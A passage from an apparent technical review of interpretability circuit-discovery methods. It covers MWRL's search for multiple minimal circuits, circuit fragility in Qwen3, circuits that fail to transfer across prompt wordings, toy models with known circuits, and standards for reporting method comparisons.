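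- **A separate reward for each proposal.** The expected total is an average of the subsets' rewards, weighted by how often the policy proposes them. A policy that always proposes one top-scoring subset already achieves the maximum, so it has no reason to look for others. Adding a size penalty makes matters worse when the minimal subsets differ in size, because only the smallest then gets the top reward.
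- **Proposing subsets in proportion to their reward.** The reward for {a, b} is the same whether or not a is sufficient alone, because one pass-or-fail answer can't distinguish the two cases. A policy that proposes {a, b} when it is minimal must also propose it when b is redundant.
- **Maximising the success rate.** The whole network always passes, so a policy can succeed every time without finding a small subset.

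The theorem concerns what each objective rewards in the worst case, so a particular training run could still stumble on several answers.

MWRL instead compares proposals within a group. It assumes that adding units to a sufficient subset never breaks it, in which case each accepted subset guarantees that every larger set containing it is sufficient too. A proposal's credit is the share of these guarantees that the group would lose without it:

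credit of S = probability that a random set contains S but no other accepted proposal

The random set includes each unit with probability 0.7. Suppose a group contains {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}, all sufficient. {a, c} scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, the probability that the random set contains a and c but not b. {b, c} also scores 0.147, but {a, b, c} scores 0 because every set that contains it also contains the other two. If {a, b, c} were the only success, it would score 0.343, so the policy can still learn from an oversized subset before it finds a smaller one. Two copies of the same subset both score 0, which pushes the policy towards different subsets.

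Tsui and colleagues first tested MWRL on eight logic formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18.1 minimal subsets, all known in advance. MWRL found 12.1 of them on average. A standard policy-gradient method with a size penalty found 1.3, and the two best alternatives, also with size penalties, found 4.3. Without a penalty, the standard method found none and proposed sets of 12 variables.

### Many circuits in Qwen3, and how fragile they are

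The same method was used to search for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, with its weights frozen. The units were the model's 448 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks, and the prompts were multiple-choice questions from ten MMLU subjects. Each unit outside a circuit was set to its value on another question from the same subject. A circuit passed if its faithfulness, by the KL definition, was at least 0.8.

Tsui and colleagues found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject that were locally minimal, meaning that removing any single unit made them fail. In one subject, 14 circuits with a median size of 55 units contained 189 different units in total, only 7 of which were in all 14. A typical unit appeared in about four of the circuits. Anyone who used one of these circuits as the reference would count most of the units in the others as errors.

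However, the researchers found the circuits for each subject on only 12 questions, and the circuits did not pass the verifier again on 24 new ones, where their faithfulness averaged 0.38. Some of the variety may therefore come from overfitting to the original questions rather than from real backup mechanisms. ACDC-style greedy search did about as well on the new questions, at 0.42, while no ranking or learned mask exceeded 0.15.

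That comparison puts the rankings and masks at a disadvantage. Their circuits had to match the size of MWRL's smallest circuit for each subject, while ACDC's could keep their own size. The researchers also trained the hard-concrete mask for only 300 steps, a tenth as many as Arora and colleagues used, and did not equalise computation across the methods.

Tsui and colleagues also tested whether adding units can break a circuit. They took circuits that had passed the verifier, restored random extra units to their clean values and ran the verifier again. In Qwen3-1.7B, 83% of 630 enlarged circuits failed. In Qwen3-8B, 56% of more than 3,000 failed, though mostly by a small margin. A circuit may fail because an added unit works against the answer or depends on another unit that is still ablated.

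This undermines the assumption behind MWRL's credit rule, so the researchers claim only that its circuits are locally minimal. It also matters for rankings, because faithfulness can fall as a circuit grows. A 200-unit circuit may reach a faithfulness of 0.9 while some larger circuits don't, so the smallest size above a threshold is a less stable score than it appears.

Each enlarged circuit still contained the sufficient circuit it came from, but greedy search inside the enlarged circuits that failed found a sufficient subset only about 70% of the time. About half of the successful searches returned the original circuit, and the rest returned a different one.

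### Circuits that depend on the wording

The failure on new questions makes it important to know how much a circuit depends on its prompts. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) studied this in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which a prompt lists the object in each of several boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them.

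They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter. For example, an indirect-object sentence might mention three people instead of two, or use the passive. For each variant, they scored edges with EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then tested this circuit on 200 prompts from another variant and compared its faithfulness with that of the other variant's own circuit. A shortfall counted as a failure only if it exceeded the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

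| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for retrieving the first entity in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth.

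The totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplied three quarters of the pairs. A failure could be small, as long as it exceeded the noise, and it doesn't prove that the model uses a different mechanism. The second variant might use the same mechanism but need more than 5% of the edges, or EAP-IG might have missed edges that matter only for that variant. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are harder to explain in these ways, and Rai and colleagues treat them as their strongest evidence.

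A single circuit can also contain two mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found on addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on that task and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit had 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks had 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Nearly all its edges were also in the single-task circuits: 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. High faithfulness on a varied dataset therefore doesn't show that the model handles every prompt in the same way.

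Rai and colleagues suggest clustering prompts by their attribution scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right, since errors in the scores could also produce clusters.

### Transfer across tasks

MAttr's rankings look less dependent on the prompts, since they transferred well in Llama between arithmetic and questions about months. Across pairs of tasks, a ranking from one task recovered more compactness on the other when the two tasks' scores were more closely correlated.

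The two sets of results are compatible. MAttr ranked whole heads and blocks, and a head can serve two tasks through different edges. Compactness requires only that the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, which is easier to satisfy than matching the model's logit difference. Arora and colleagues also chose strong transfers to display.

MWRL, which used a different method and model, gives some independent support for shared arithmetic units. Tsui and colleagues searched Qwen3-8B for the circuits behind 24 simple behaviours and pooled those they found for each behaviour. A pooled set favoured the right answer 86% of the time on average on its own behaviour, compared with 8% on behaviours from other families. The arithmetic sets also worked on most of the other arithmetic behaviours. The evidence is thin, with at most ten prompts per behaviour.

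MWRL's search found no small circuit for grammar, including subject–verb agreement, although RelP found subject–verb agreement circuits of about 200 MLP neurons in Llama. The RelP circuits kept every attention head active, whereas MWRL could ablate heads too. Failing to find a small circuit in one basis is therefore weak evidence that none exists in another.

These transfer experiments show that the important units can change with the prompts. But none of them ran all the leading attribution methods on the same variants, so the best method might still be the same for every variant.

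### Models whose circuit is known

Researchers can check a method more directly on a model they built themselves. On compiled transformers, Edge Pruning succeeded, but ACDC succeeded only with zero ablation. On the benchmark's small trained transformer, mask-based and gradient-based methods scored nearly the same.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* tests attribution methods on a one-layer transformer with built-in AND, OR and additive edges. When the methods added corruption to a clean run, greedy search, learned masks and single-gradient estimates all found every AND and additive edge. Greedy search and masks found some of the OR edges, and the gradient estimates found none. When the methods removed corruption instead, the results for AND and OR edges were reversed.

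The gradient result applies to methods such as EAP. Integrated Gradients should not miss both units in an OR pair, because it splits the credit between them. The toy result for masks may be too favourable, because Edge Pruning kept few AND edges in GPT-2 small.

Toy models leave open whether a method would work on ordinary language. As a compromise, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, train a five-layer model on children's stories and allow only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. This forces neurons to specialise. Given descriptions of the neurons, a language model predicted when they would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model of similar quality. In 14 of 15 examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit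 had 12 neurons.

The units in this model are known, but Korznikov and colleagues had to find the circuits by ablation and search. They used the model to compare ways of learning features and left attribution methods for others to test. No benchmark yet seems to compare gradients with learned masks across a range of models with known circuits, so the evidence that either method recovers the true mechanism comes from a handful of very small networks.

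### Seeds, sample size and tuning

Repeated runs show which differences are too small to interpret. Arora and colleagues trained MAttr on heads and blocks with three random seeds. On nine of the twelve model–task pairs, the standard deviation of CPR was about 0.03 or less. On the other three, all in Llama, it was 0.11 for multiple choice, 0.19 for the easier science questions and 0.43 for the harder ones. The standard deviation of compactness was at most 0.02 on every pair.

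MAttr's lead in CPR is much larger than this variation, but its compactness lead over ten-step IG, 0.48 to 0.47, is not convincing. To two decimal places, MAttr was ahead on seven pairs, tied on three and behind on two.

The small number of tasks limits what a significance test can show. On edges, MAttr's average CPR was 0.28 higher with uniform budgets than with log-uniform ones, and uniform budgets won on eight of twelve model-task pairs, but the p-value was 0.23. For a method tested on only three pairs, like the benchmark's original learned mask, the p-value can't fall below 0.25 even if the method wins or loses on all three. The twelve pairs also aren't fully independent, since half use Llama and a third use the indirect-object task, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the p-values suggest.

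The units a method selects can vary more than its score does. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* generated 30 circuits per method with different seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits differed. For indirect-object circuits of 1,000 edges, combining both directions of corruption reduced the average difference by 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Edge Pruning circuits made without this combination must therefore have differed by at least 90 edges on average. EAP's stability does not prove that its circuits are good, because a method that misses every OR edge cannot vary in which of them it selects.

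Using a small number of prompts also adds error. With 50 test questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points. Testing two circuits on the same questions reduces the noise in the difference between their scores, but only if they tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Doubling IG's steps raised its CPR on heads and blocks by more than half, and training MAttr ten times as long raised its CPR from 2.06 to 2.30. A version of MAttr with on-off masks and log-uniform budgets averaged 1.82 but scored 0.25, no better than random, on indirect objects in Qwen. Someone who had tried only that version on that task would have concluded that the whole approach failed.

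Arora and colleagues tuned both MAttr and the baselines, but unevenly. They tuned MAttr's learning rate jointly with Adam's ε for the finer bases, but to save computation they varied the masks' sparsity settings at only one learning rate. Better-tuned masks might close some of the gap.

### What a convincing comparison must report

A comparison should give results for at least two replacement values and both directions of corruption, and say which of these each method used in training, so that readers can tell if a method does best only under the intervention it trained on. It should also report faithfulness and the right-answer rate at every circuit size, with the same measures for a random ranking, because adding units can break a circuit and a single average can hide this.

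The prompts should include several wordings of each task, with some held back until the rankings are final. When a circuit found on one wording is tested on another, its score means little unless it is compared with the score of a circuit of the same size found on the new wording. Rai and colleagues' resampled noise estimate is a good way to judge whether the two scores differ by more than noise.

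Where a reference set exists, researchers should test a method's selection for sufficiency before counting the reference units it lacks as errors. The test takes one forward pass per prompt. If the selection passes, it may be another right answer, and researchers should then check whether it still passes on new prompts.

Each trained method needs runs with several seeds, and every method, including the baselines, needs a similar amount of tuning. The report should give the number of settings tried and the total forward and backward passes, including those used to search for settings. It should also give the spread of the difference between two methods on the same prompts, because separate error bars can hide a consistent lead or make a chance lead look reliable.
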